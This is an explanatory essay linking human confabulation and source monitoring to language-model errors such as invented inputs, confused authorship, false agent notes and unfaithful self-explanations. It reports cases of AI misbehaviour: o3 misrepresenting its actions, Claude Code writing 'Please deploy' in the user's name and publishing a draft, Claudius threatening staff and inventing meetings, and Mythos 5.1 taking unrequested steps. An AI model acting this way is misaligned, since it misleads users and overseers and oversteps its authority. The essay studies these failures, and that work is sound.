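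To measure how much a description of the patient changed the answers, Vohra used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions of answers P and Q, it is

JSD = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where H is the entropy, here with logarithms to base 2. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no answers in common. For the mole, P is 100% refusal, with entropy 0, and Q is 94% melanoma and 6% refusal, with entropy 0.327. Their average is 47% melanoma and 53% refusal, with entropy 0.997. The divergence is therefore 0.997 − 0.164, or about 0.83.

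This number combines two effects of describing the patient: changes in whether a model gives a diagnosis and changes in which diagnosis it gives. Claude's 0.83 comes entirely from the change from refusing to answering. GPT-5.4's highest value was lower, at 0.59, but the description also changed which disease it named. It named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77% of its replies for 32-year-old Black men and women, and none of its diagnoses for them matched those it gave when the prompt didn't describe the patient.

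Both patterns have some basis in medicine, since melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. Vohra says his experiment can't separate bias in the training data from a reasonable use of such statistics. But the statistics can't justify diagnosing melanoma, because most moles are harmless, even in 65-year-old white men. A model guessing from base rates alone should usually have said the mole was harmless. Claude also justified one diagnosis of sarcoidosis by citing "demographics and classic pattern", although it had received no X-ray.

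### Blank and mismatched images

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports "mirage rates" of 57.3–75.0% for 14 models. This looks similar to the figure from Asadi and colleagues but measures something different, because the models always received an image. It was the right image in a quarter of cases, and otherwise a different image of the same general kind, an image of an unrelated kind, or a plain black rectangle.

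They divided the number of wrongly accepted images by the number of all images, including the right ones. Since only three-quarters of the images were wrong, a model that answered everything would get a rate of 75%, the highest possible. The share of wrong images that a model accepted is

accepted share = mirage rate × 4/3,

so their range corresponds to 76–100%. The weakest models accepted practically everything.

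If half of the images had been the right ones, a model that answered every question would have had a mirage rate of only 50%, even though it behaved the same way. The task is also harder in one way than noticing that no image exists, because a model given the wrong chest X-ray has a real X-ray to describe, which may have no sign that it belongs to another patient. A black rectangle should be much easier to reject.

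### Missing files and tools that don't exist

The same problem occurs with missing attachments, templates with a blank where the document should be, and requests to use a tool the model doesn't have. Anthropic calls the resulting inventions "input hallucinations".

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used 500 prompts that required an unavailable tool and another 500 that referred to missing context. It reported the share of replies that did *not* invent anything, so higher is better. The later figures for Claude Opus 4.7 appear in *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a press report. The last column here is simply the remainder:

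| Missing | Model | Did not invent | Invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| Tool | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Tool | Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| Tool | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| Context | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| Context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 8.2% |

The press report reverses the figures in one place, giving "input hallucination rates around 90 percent". It also describes the rates as similar to OpenAI's error rates of 5.8% with web browsing and 10.9% without, which makes sense only if Anthropic's rates are around 10%. Even then, OpenAI's figures measure how often replies contain incorrect information, which is a different failure from inventing the contents of a missing file.

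Mythos Preview made inventions about tools about a fifth as often as Opus 4.6. The differences between the two newest models in the table are much smaller. If each model answered each of 500 prompts once, the two-point gap on missing context could easily be chance, while the gap of almost five points on tools probably isn't. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, so a newer model isn't always better at this.

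Opus 4.7 scored 91.8% on missing context and declined about 96% of the time overall in Vohra's experiment, which suggests that it usually notices when something is missing. But its 94 melanoma diagnoses in Vohra's experiment show that an average can hide prompts on which it nearly always fails. Vohra's prompts also claimed that an image was attached and demanded a completed form, both of which probably made the task harder.

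Besides stating that a program had worked, the earlier Claude models often wrote out a tool call and then its result, as if a real computer had replied. A model requests a tool by writing text in a set format. Normally the surrounding software then stops the model and runs the tool. If no tool is connected, the software may not recognize the request, and the model goes on writing. In its training data, a tool call is usually followed by a result, so the model is likely to write a result next. The invented result then stays in the context, where the model can treat it as something that happened. Mythos Preview, by contrast, usually stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

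Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports a score for input hallucination, which means inventing or seriously misrepresenting files, tool results or earlier messages from the user. Lower scores are better. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, acted as an investigator in about half of roughly 4,100 simulated sessions and judged all of them on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including this one. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than previous Claude models. The card's chapter on honesty has no separate test with unavailable tools or missing attachments, so the improvement can't be added to the percentages in the table.

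Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are hard to interpret, because the judge applies every measure to nearly every session, whatever the session is about. The maximum score is 10, so if only 1% of the sessions gave a model a chance to invent a file, inventing one every time could raise its average by at most 0.1. A low score might therefore mean that the model is honest about missing input, or that the sessions rarely tested this.

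The card also has some evidence on whether a model's internal activity reflects that it is inventing something. Anthropic used a program that translates this activity into sentences on transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some, Mythos 5.1 made something up while the translation indicated that the model represented the content as fabricated. In others, it took an important step that the user hadn't asked for, and the translation indicated that the model represented the user as having approved.

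If the translations are right, only the second pattern resembles confabulation, since a confabulating patient doesn't know that the statement is false. But the internal activity came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic selected the transcripts because something had gone wrong in them, so they can't show how common either pattern is. Translating an internal state into words may make it seem more definite than it is.

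### When the beginning of a conversation is gone

A model can also lose information it has received. A long conversation or a day of work by a software agent may exceed the maximum length of the context. Many products then replace the older part of the context with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic lists compaction among the blind spots of its audit. The audit simulates compaction but has limited coverage of very long sessions, and Anthropic notes that compaction can change how models act.

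Compaction makes the right answer more complicated. Suppose a user uploads a lease in the morning and asks about the deposit. By the afternoon, the context holds only a note that the user shared a lease and that the deposit is two months' rent. The user now asks what clause 14 says about pets. The model no longer has that clause and could easily make up a typical one, but it would also be false to say that nobody had sent a lease. The model should say that it no longer has the full text and ask for it again.

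A test that only removes attachments can't show whether a model would do this. A model could learn to check for a file at the start of a conversation and still invent the details of one it had lost. The summary could also be wrong. If it misstated the deposit as three months' rent, the model would repeat a false statement that agreed with everything in its context, and only someone with the original lease could correct it.

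## Who said what: memory for the source of a statement

A model that answers questions from its own summary of a lease relies on text it wrote. It can flag a possible error in the summary only if it distinguishes the lease's words from its own. People have a similar problem with memories, since some come from things they saw or heard and others from things they only imagined. Psychologists call the ability to tell these apart "reality monitoring".

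### Clues instead of labels

In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that memories are not labelled with their source, so people work it out from clues. Memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place, while memories of imagined events usually contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them.

These clues can mislead. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to later mistake an imagined word for one they had heard if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice instead of their own. Vivid imagery can also make people misjudge what they are seeing now. In an experiment reported in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, people who had rated their imagery as more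 vivid on earlier trials were more likely to think they had seen an image when there was none.

People also check a memory against what they know. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* gives the example of a memory of a flying pig, which a person can dismiss as imagined because pigs can't fly. Outside evidence can also support a memory, as when an old train ticket makes someone surer that they took a trip.

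Garrison's group, which included Johnson, gave 45 volunteers familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Some pairs were complete, and others lacked the second word, which the volunteers had to supply. They saw or heard each pair, then said it aloud or just thought it. Later they received only the first word and had to decide whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it, or never encountered the pair.

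The volunteers recognized pairs they had completed themselves better than pairs they were given complete (90% against 83%, after a correction for false alarms). But when they mistook the source, they more often took imagined words for perceived ones than the reverse. They also had more trouble identifying their own words when the pairs were spoken than when they were written, presumably because inner speech is more like a voice than like print.

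Johnson and Raye attribute the lopsided errors to the "it had to be you" effect. People expect to remember thinking something up, so if a word comes to mind without any trace of effort, they conclude that someone else supplied it.

### Why Schnider separates filtering from monitoring

The retired psychiatrist who kept leaving therapy sessions had treated patients for years. She could have judged correctly that her memories of them were genuine and still have gone to look for them. *Simultaneous Reality Filtering and Encoding of Thoughts* (Thézé, Manuel and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reality filtering, which determines whether a thought refers to the present, from reality monitoring, which determines whether a person experienced a past event or only thought about it.

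Schnider holds that source-memory tests don't predict which patients will act on their confabulations. He argues that the usual tests require conscious effort and use a different part of the frontal lobe from his picture task, although that task resembles them because people have to tell the second run from the first. Liverani and colleagues add that people are slower and make more errors when they retrieve the source of a memory than when they do the picture task, and that the accompanying brain signal starts at about 400 milliseconds instead of 200–300.

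These differences show that the tests measure something else, but only comparing patients can show which ability matters for confabulation. For such a comparison, Schnider cites his own unpublished data and a 1997 study by Johnson and two colleagues, in which source tests failed to separate confabulating patients from others. This is little evidence for a general claim. His objection is also stronger against the tests than against Johnson's theory, because the theory includes quick, automatic judgements as well as deliberate ones. Garrison and colleagues count some confabulations about the present as source errors, in which a patient retrieves an old memory with too little information about its origin and mistakes it for current experience.

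Schnider's group has suggested how the two abilities might be connected. Thézé and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 18 healthy people during a version of the picture task. A signal they associate with storing a memory began about 210 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and the reality-filtering signal began about 35 milliseconds later. They propose that the brain stores a thought while filtering it, so that the memory later carries a trace of the result. This would explain why confabulating patients sometimes remember events as real when they have only talked about them. However, participants never had to tell real events from imagined ones, so the experiment shows only that the timing would allow such a process.

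### One trial with a language model

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted the word-pair task for six open models, using word pairs from an earlier study with people. Four of the models were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and the others were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

Suppose a model receives the word "bed" next to a blank. It fills in "pillow" and rates how closely the two words are related. On the next trial it receives "doctor" and "nurse", copies "nurse", and rates the pair. After ten such pairs, the model receives new instructions in the same conversation, followed by the word "bed" alone. It must answer whether the partner of "bed" was "internal" (its own word) or "external" (the user's), and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. A longer version has 20 pairs.

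In this example, the model wrote both "pillow" and "nurse" in its replies, so recognizing its own messages isn't enough. It has to find the user's message containing "bed" and check whether there was a blank next to that word.

Ranjan and colleagues also ran an easier experiment, in which the model judged the source of a word straight after producing or copying it. All six models identified 100% of their own words, but their results for the user's words varied, which makes the perfect score less impressive. In a version that spread each trial over four messages, the smallest Gemma also attributed about half of the user's words to itself. In the version with a single reply per trial, the same model failed to copy the user's word 63% of the time. If a model has replaced the user's word with one of its own, "internal" is arguably a correct answer.

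With the delay, the models did much worse on their own words. Without feedback, they attributed 76% of the user's words correctly but only 38% of their own. When Ranjan and colleagues told them after each answer whether it was right, both figures became about 57%. The effect of feedback is easier to see from how often the models answered "external":

| Condition | "External" for the user's words | "External" for the model's own words | Difference |
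| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 76% | 62% | 15 points |
| Feedback | 57% | 43% | 13 points |

Feedback made the models answer "external" less often for both their own words and the user's. This raised their accuracy on their own words and lowered it on the user's, so average accuracy stayed at about 57%.

### Telling the sources apart, or preferring one answer

To separate a real ability from a preference for one answer, Ranjan and colleagues used a standard measure called d′,

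d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of its own words that a model calls internal, F is the share of the user's words that it calls internal, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that calls 80% of its own words and 20% of the user's words internal scores 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. A model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0.

Without feedback, most of the models scored close to 0. One of the 27-billion-parameter Gemmas attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations. The models' average therefore resembles the lopsided errors that people make, but people still tell the sources apart much better than chance, whereas most of these models mainly preferred the answer "external". The researchers varied the order of the two options, so a habit of picking the first one can't explain this preference.

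Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of 2.01 in the shorter conversations and 1.62 in the longer ones. Feedback raised its score in the shorter conversations to 2.28, where a correction for small samples limits the maximum to about 2.8.

The smallest Gemma's score moved in the opposite direction, to −0.95, so it systematically gave the wrong answer. It probably had some information about the source and used it backwards. Each list contained equal numbers of both kinds of word, so a model that repeated the last answer announced as correct would also be wrong slightly more often than right, but it would score only about −0.3.

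In the delayed test, confidence did not predict whether an answer was right. In conversations with both right and wrong answers, average confidence in the two differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale, because two small effects cancelled out. Without feedback, confidence was 0.06 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and with feedback it was 0.06 points lower. Confidence depended mostly on which model answered. Similarly, in the earlier study with people, certainty about imagined words was equally high for right and wrong answers.

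Feedback also made Llama 3.3's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy in the shorter conversations, even though its answers improved. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this to different levels of confidence for the two sources. Among the user's words, its confidence tracked its accuracy better with feedback than without.

### Why a transcript isn't enough

A person in this experiment relies on a fading memory, but a model receives the conversation again each time it answers, so it should be able to look up the answer. Part of the conversation may have been missing, but that is probably not the main reason for the models' errors. Ranjan and colleagues used the default context length of Ollama, the program that ran the models, and a default that was too short would have cut off the earliest pairs. However, without feedback, doubling the number of pairs lowered accuracy only slightly, and Llama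 3.3 did well with the same software.

The models may also have lacked a good way to use the text. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they could not find the pair first and then check for a blank. A transcript labels each message with its speaker, but a model still has to carry that information from the label to the answer.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same text into a conversation as the model's own message, as the user's, or as a system message, so that only the label differed, and then asked the model who had written it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B answered "you", meaning the model, with a probability of 77% when the text was labelled as its own and at most 7% when it was labelled otherwise.

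Only seven of the 25 open models they tested recognized their own messages. All seven were among the 13 whose internal activity clearly set the model's own messages apart. If the two properties were unrelated, all seven would fall within those 13 with a probability of

C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700, or about 0.4%,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n. Reasoning didn't make up for a missing internal mark. The eight models that could reason but had no mark claimed at most 8% of their own messages.

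Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the models. When they gave a model's own message the internal values of a user's message, the model almost stopped identifying the message as its own. The reverse edit made models identify the user's messages as their own, though the size of this effect varied a lot. The edited models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about the message's content or simple arithmetic, so a model can misidentify who wrote a message while still reporting its content correctly.

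This result helps explain why having the transcript isn't enough, but the number of models that pass depends on the set-up. When the message answered a user's request instead of opening the conversation, five models recognized their own messages, including two that weren't among the original seven. The text didn't have to be something the model had written, so the experiment tested whether models could read a label and doesn't show whether they could recognize their own writing without one.

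Users have reported a more harmful version of this confusion. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding tool to find errors in a draft article. The tool listed five typos, then wrote that they were intentional, added "Please deploy", and published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer questioned this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" Young describes similar cases in which the tool, while monitoring training runs, wrote messages to itself in the user's name and followed them.

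In *Claude mixes up who said what*, a follow-up from April 2026, Dwyer suspected that the software around the model had labelled the model's text as the user's. If so, the model had correctly read a wrong label. But other people had reported similar behaviour with different products, often when a conversation was near its maximum length. The raw context would show whether the software or the model was at fault, because a correct label there would mean that the model had misread it.

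The record may also leave out how a model arrived at its words. Young notes that many systems delete a model's earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message. In Johnson and Raye's theory, traces of mental effort help people recognize their own ideas. A model's reasoning is probably the closest equivalent to those traces. The models Ranjan and colleagues tested wrote no reasoning, so deletion can't explain their results, but it could make the task harder for newer models.

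### False notes that an agent keeps using

In a method called Reflexion, a software agent that fails at a task writes a short explanation of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied what happens when the explanation is false.

Dixit and colleagues used old logs of GPT-3.5 in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. They report that all 14 of the agent's notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation displayed the real task at every restart.

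To find agents that were stuck, they measured how often the notes repeated themselves:

repetition rate = notes that nearly copy an earlier one / (all notes − 1).

The first note has no earlier note to match, so the formula leaves it out. In a set of 14 notes, if ten of the 13 later notes are near copies, the rate is 10/13, or 0.77. Dixit and colleagues called an environment (one task in one simulated house) frozen if the rate was at least 0.5. Of the 50 environments in which the agent had failed at least once, 16 were frozen. The agent wrote 121 notes in these 16 environments, and none named the right object.

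The repetition rate correlated strongly (0.81) with the number of trials an agent needed. Part of this correlation comes from how the rate is measured, because each failure adds a note, and each new note has more earlier notes to resemble.

The zero is also worth checking. Dixit and colleagues used the name of each game's folder to identify the right object. If they matched some logs with the wrong folders, correct notes would look false. Comparing the folder names with the task descriptions in the logs would show whether they did.

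They call the problem memory confabulation and link it to failures of reality monitoring. But the agent may have treated the notes as its own and followed them instead of the task description. Asking it where the tomato came from would help distinguish a mistake about the source from misplaced trust in a note.

To see whether the notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues erased them before each trial. In two environments the agent then succeeded at once, where it had needed seven and eight trials with notes. It still failed in the other 14, which they attribute to the difficulty of the tasks. But by their own figures, the original agent solved ten of those 14 in two to nine trials, so by the same reasoning the notes would have helped there. They also report that the original agent solved none of the 16 within ten trials, which contradicts those figures.

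### Extracting the failures by program

Dixit and colleagues suggest that agents invent explanations because they learn only that they have failed, not why. Their remedy was a program that searched the record for actions to which the simulation had replied "Nothing happens", and for actions the agent kept repeating. It put these into the prompt for the next note. The results for the 16 environments were:

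| Model and method | Notes naming the right object | Average repetition rate | Solved within ten trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, notes erased | No notes | No notes | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, failures extracted by program | 86% | 0.10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary notes | 100% | 0.53 | 2 |

When the prompt included the extracted failures, 134 of 156 notes named the right object. But the new prompt also restated the task and told the agent to name exact objects, and either change could have produced much of the improvement. To isolate the effect of the extracted failures, the researchers would need to test the same prompt without them.

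The remedy did more to correct the notes than to help the agent solve the tasks. A smaller experiment on programming problems had a similar outcome. When the program named the test that the agent's code had failed, all 18 new notes mentioned the type of error. The agent solved two of four problems both before and after the change, gaining one and losing another.

GPT-4o-mini, which is newer than GPT-3.5 but already old by 2026, named the right object in all 142 of its notes without any remedy. The mistaken tasks may therefore have been mainly a problem of GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini nevertheless solved only two environments. In one environment, it failed nine times in a row because it copied the format of its notes into its commands, so the simulation received planning text it couldn't carry out.

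## Accounts of one's own workings and actions

An agent that writes a note about why it failed is explaining its own behaviour, and people often get such explanations wrong too. Some of the clearest cases come from patients who had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres as a treatment for severe epilepsy.

Each hemisphere sees the opposite half of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, but usually only the left can speak. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues used this to study how a patient explains an action whose cause the speaking hemisphere never saw. In their best-known experiment, described in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, they showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. He then chose matching cards, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, his left hemisphere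 could explain the chicken but had not seen the snow scene. He still replied that it was simple, because you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Another patient could read with his right hemisphere. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that when the experimenters flashed the command "stand up" to that hemisphere, he stood and explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch." Gazzaniga calls the left-hemisphere process that produces such explanations the interpreter.

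These patients didn't make up everything. When a picture was shown only to the right hemisphere, they typically said they had seen nothing. The review *Split-Brain* describes a patient known as Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand in response to the word "Texas" and whose comments showed no insight into why. So a patient could correctly deny having seen a picture and still invent a reason for an action the picture had caused. Perhaps people find it easier to accept that they saw nothing than that they acted for no reason they know of.

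### Reasons for choices people never made

Healthy people also explain choices they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed volunteers pairs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, they used a card trick in three of the 15 trials to hand over the rejected face instead. Volunteers missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some justified their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had.

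This effect is called choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that earlier comparisons found no significant difference between the false reasons and real ones in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity.

Forgetting alone doesn't seem to explain choice blindness. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated 20 faces on a ten-point scale and then justified some of their ratings, three of which the researchers had changed by three points. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. When the researchers told them that some ratings were wrong and asked for the originals, they gave the altered rating on only 3% of the trials. They also remembered their original ratings no better on the trials where they had noticed the change. Some of them probably could have spotted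 the false rating but didn't check it against their memory before defending it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports changes in pupil size and behaviour that suggest people register some swaps without mentioning them.

Choice blindness is limited to recent choices that usually matter little, but anosognosia, unawareness of one's own impairment, can concern something as obvious as a paralysed arm. A patient may insist that the arm works, or explain that it is tired. Doctors see this mostly after damage to the right hemisphere, and *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* proposes that the damage disconnects that hemisphere from Gazzaniga's interpreter. The interpreter would then describe the body without information about the paralysis, much as Anton thought that Ursula Mercz's brain had no information about her blindness. This proposal doesn't explain why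 many patients with right-hemisphere damage know that they are paralysed.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models can also give a plausible but false account of how they reached an answer. The Anthropic study that found a default "can't answer" response in Claude 3.5 Haiku also showed that the model uses two routes at the same time to add 36 and 59.

One route estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a sum near 92. The other route handles only the last digit. The model has in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither route is enough alone, since 92 is only approximate and 85, 95 and 105 all end in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

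When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The routes the researchers had traced include no such step.

The evidence for the last-digit route is fairly good, because the researchers tested it by intervening in the model. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in certain citations. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the model has to add 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to find the last digit.

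The model's explanation describes a correct way to add, but not the way the model added. The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through whatever adjustments to its weights improve its predictions, so its explanation need not match its method.

The model's mistaken explanation may have a different cause from the split-brain patient's. Surgeons had cut the connection between what the patient's right hemisphere saw and what his left hemisphere said. When a model explains an earlier answer, it can still draw on the internal activity that accompanied that answer, so the information may be available but unused. The model may therefore be more like Sagana and colleagues' participants. The case is also a single example from a small model released in 2024, so it can't show how often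 models' explanations differ from their workings.

### Which input the answer rested on

A model's false account of how it did arithmetic is hard to detect without tracing its internal activity, but its account of which input mattered is easier to test because a researcher can remove that input. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, used this method on ten models that accept both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

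In one task, a model had to name a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster. It also had to state which genres it would have named from each alone. The researchers then gave it each input separately. A model's account was wrong if, for example, it answered "drama, romance" with both inputs, said that the summary alone would have led to the same answer, and then answered only "drama" from the summary.

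The table shows how often each pattern appeared in the models' accounts of themselves and in their behaviour, over all ten models:

| What would have given the same genres | According to the models | When tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the summary | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Only the poster | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one alone | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither one alone | 14.3% | 38.0% |

The models needed both inputs far more often than their accounts implied. The columns compare totals, so even identical percentages wouldn't prove that the accounts were right about each film.

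Javadov and colleagues also gave the models one input and asked what they would answer if they had the other one too. The models predicted a different answer for a median of 9.6% of films. When the researchers supplied the missing input, the answers changed for a median of 70.1%. Strict scoring explains part of the 70.1%, since adding or dropping one genre counted as a change, but a looser rule still gave 62.9%.

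The wording of the question also explains part of the gap. The prompt included a hint that models were expected to repeat their current answer if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this hint raised the median predicted change from 10.3% to 32.0% for two models. Asking for a self-report can also change the answer, even when the inputs stay the same. Javadov and colleagues checked for this by using the same kind of prompt on both sides of the comparison, and a large gap remained.

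The models could also say that their input was insufficient, and they did so for a median of 11.6% of the film inputs. The answer changed in 77.6% of the cases with such a warning, but answers changed about 70% of the time overall, so warnings placed at random would have been right almost as often. Javadov and colleagues nevertheless describe the warnings as precise, based on the 77.6% figure. More seriously, the warnings covered only 13.9% of the answers that changed. A person reading the other 86% would have had no sign that the poster or the summary mattered.

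In a smaller test with 55 questions about driving, the models' accounts did better. Each question came with six camera views, split into two sets of three, and the dataset's annotations identified the view that contained the evidence. When a model singled out one set in its account, it chose the right one 97.3% of the time. Inferring the important set from the answers the model gave when shown each set alone was correct only 86.9% of the time. But anyone who reads a question about a car behind the vehicle can guess that it needs a rear camera. The accounts may have been accurate because the models understood the questions, so they may not show what any particular answer depended on.

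### Actions that never happened

Models also report actions they didn't take. In the study that traced the addition, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do by itself. It claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none, and its internal activity indicated that it was guessing.

In 2025 the research organization Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and found that it claimed to have run code it had no way of running. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had finished tasks that it hadn't, or made up prior experiences. When OpenAI tested o3 on tasks with an obstacle, the model misrepresented what had happened in 47% of responses to impossible coding tasks, such as those requiring network access it lacked, 61% of responses when its browsing tools were broken,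 and 87% of responses to questions about charts whose images had been removed.

OpenAI calls these figures deception rates and defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. It suggests that training can encourage deception, since a grader that can't check a claim of success may reward it. Because the definition doesn't require the model to represent the truth and hide it, some of these responses could be closer to confabulation than to lying, and the rates don't distinguish between the two.

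*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested whether models told to choose secretly from ten numbered options had a choice they could later lie about. A person who does this has a number in mind, and naming a different one later would be a lie. When the models were later asked for their choice, their answers were spread across the ten options. The transcript up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time, and that state can't have contained a different choice for each run. In a second version, the context included a particular choice, labelled as secret. The models then gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, which showed that they could keep to a choice when they had one.

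Once a model had named an option, its later explanations supported that option. Reasons also follow the option in choice blindness, where a person is handed a photo of a face and then explains why they picked it. The experiment doesn't rule out that a model could hold a secret choice. For example, a reasoning model might write one in its hidden reasoning, and later answers could draw on it if the software kept that text.

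### The shopkeeper in the blue blazer

Anthropic's *Project Vend* produced a stranger and longer-lasting error. For about a month in 2025, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner, did the physical work.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find other restocking suppliers. During the night it claimed to have gone to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

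Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Eventually it noticed the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting, which also never happened, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius passed on this explanation and went back to running the shop normally.

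Claudius's mistake is closer to behaviourally spontaneous confabulation than most errors by language models. Nobody had asked Claudius what it was wearing, and it acted on its mistake by trying to contact security. The invented meeting also resembles a secondary confabulation, like Henry's claim that he had adopted his four children, except that it led Claudius to abandon its first story instead of defending it.

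Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. The system prompt described Claudius as a digital agent and said that humans could do physical tasks for it, but it also called Claudius the owner of the machine and gave it a name, an email address and a "home office". Business owners with offices are people in nearly all the text a model learns from, so parts of the prompt made the model likely to continue as a human shopkeeper. Claudius also relied on saved notes, because the full history of the shop was too long for its context. If it recorded the conversation with Sarah in those notes, it could later have treated the conversation as fact, as GPT-3.5 may have done with its notes about a tomato. This explanation is a guess based on one episode.

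### Planting a concept in a model

All these reports were false or at least doubtful, but that doesn't prove that models never report their own states accurately. To test whether a report is accurate, researchers need to know what state the model is in, and one way to know that is to create the state themselves.

The Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey did so in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in 2025. He recorded a model's internal activity when it received the request "Tell me about" followed by a particular word, and subtracted its average activity for other words. What remains is a list of numbers, or vector, that roughly represents the word's concept. He then added this vector to the model's activity during a different conversation:

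new activity = old activity + s × (activity for the word − average activity for other words),

where s sets the strength of the change. The technique is called concept injection. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether the model noticed one and what it was about.

Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if it made sense, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. The order matters because the injected vector makes the model more likely to write about the concept. A model that had written several sentences about bread could infer from its own text that something had made it think of bread.

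Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, neither it nor any other released Claude model in the study reported one. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have only about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials, so the real rate is probably below 3%. The 20% figure is for the layer and strength that worked best, and picking the best setting after seeing the results tends to inflate a figure slightly. But a variant of the prompt gave a similar result, 18% of 50 trials.

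Explaining injected thoughts in the prompt greatly helped the model recognize them. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognized the injection.

Even the successful answers probably included made-up details. When researchers injected a concept related to text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly linked the thought to loudness or shouting, but also described it as "overly intense". Lindsey notes that the experiment can support only the claim that the model detected the concept and identified it in basic terms, and that the prompt may have suggested the rest.

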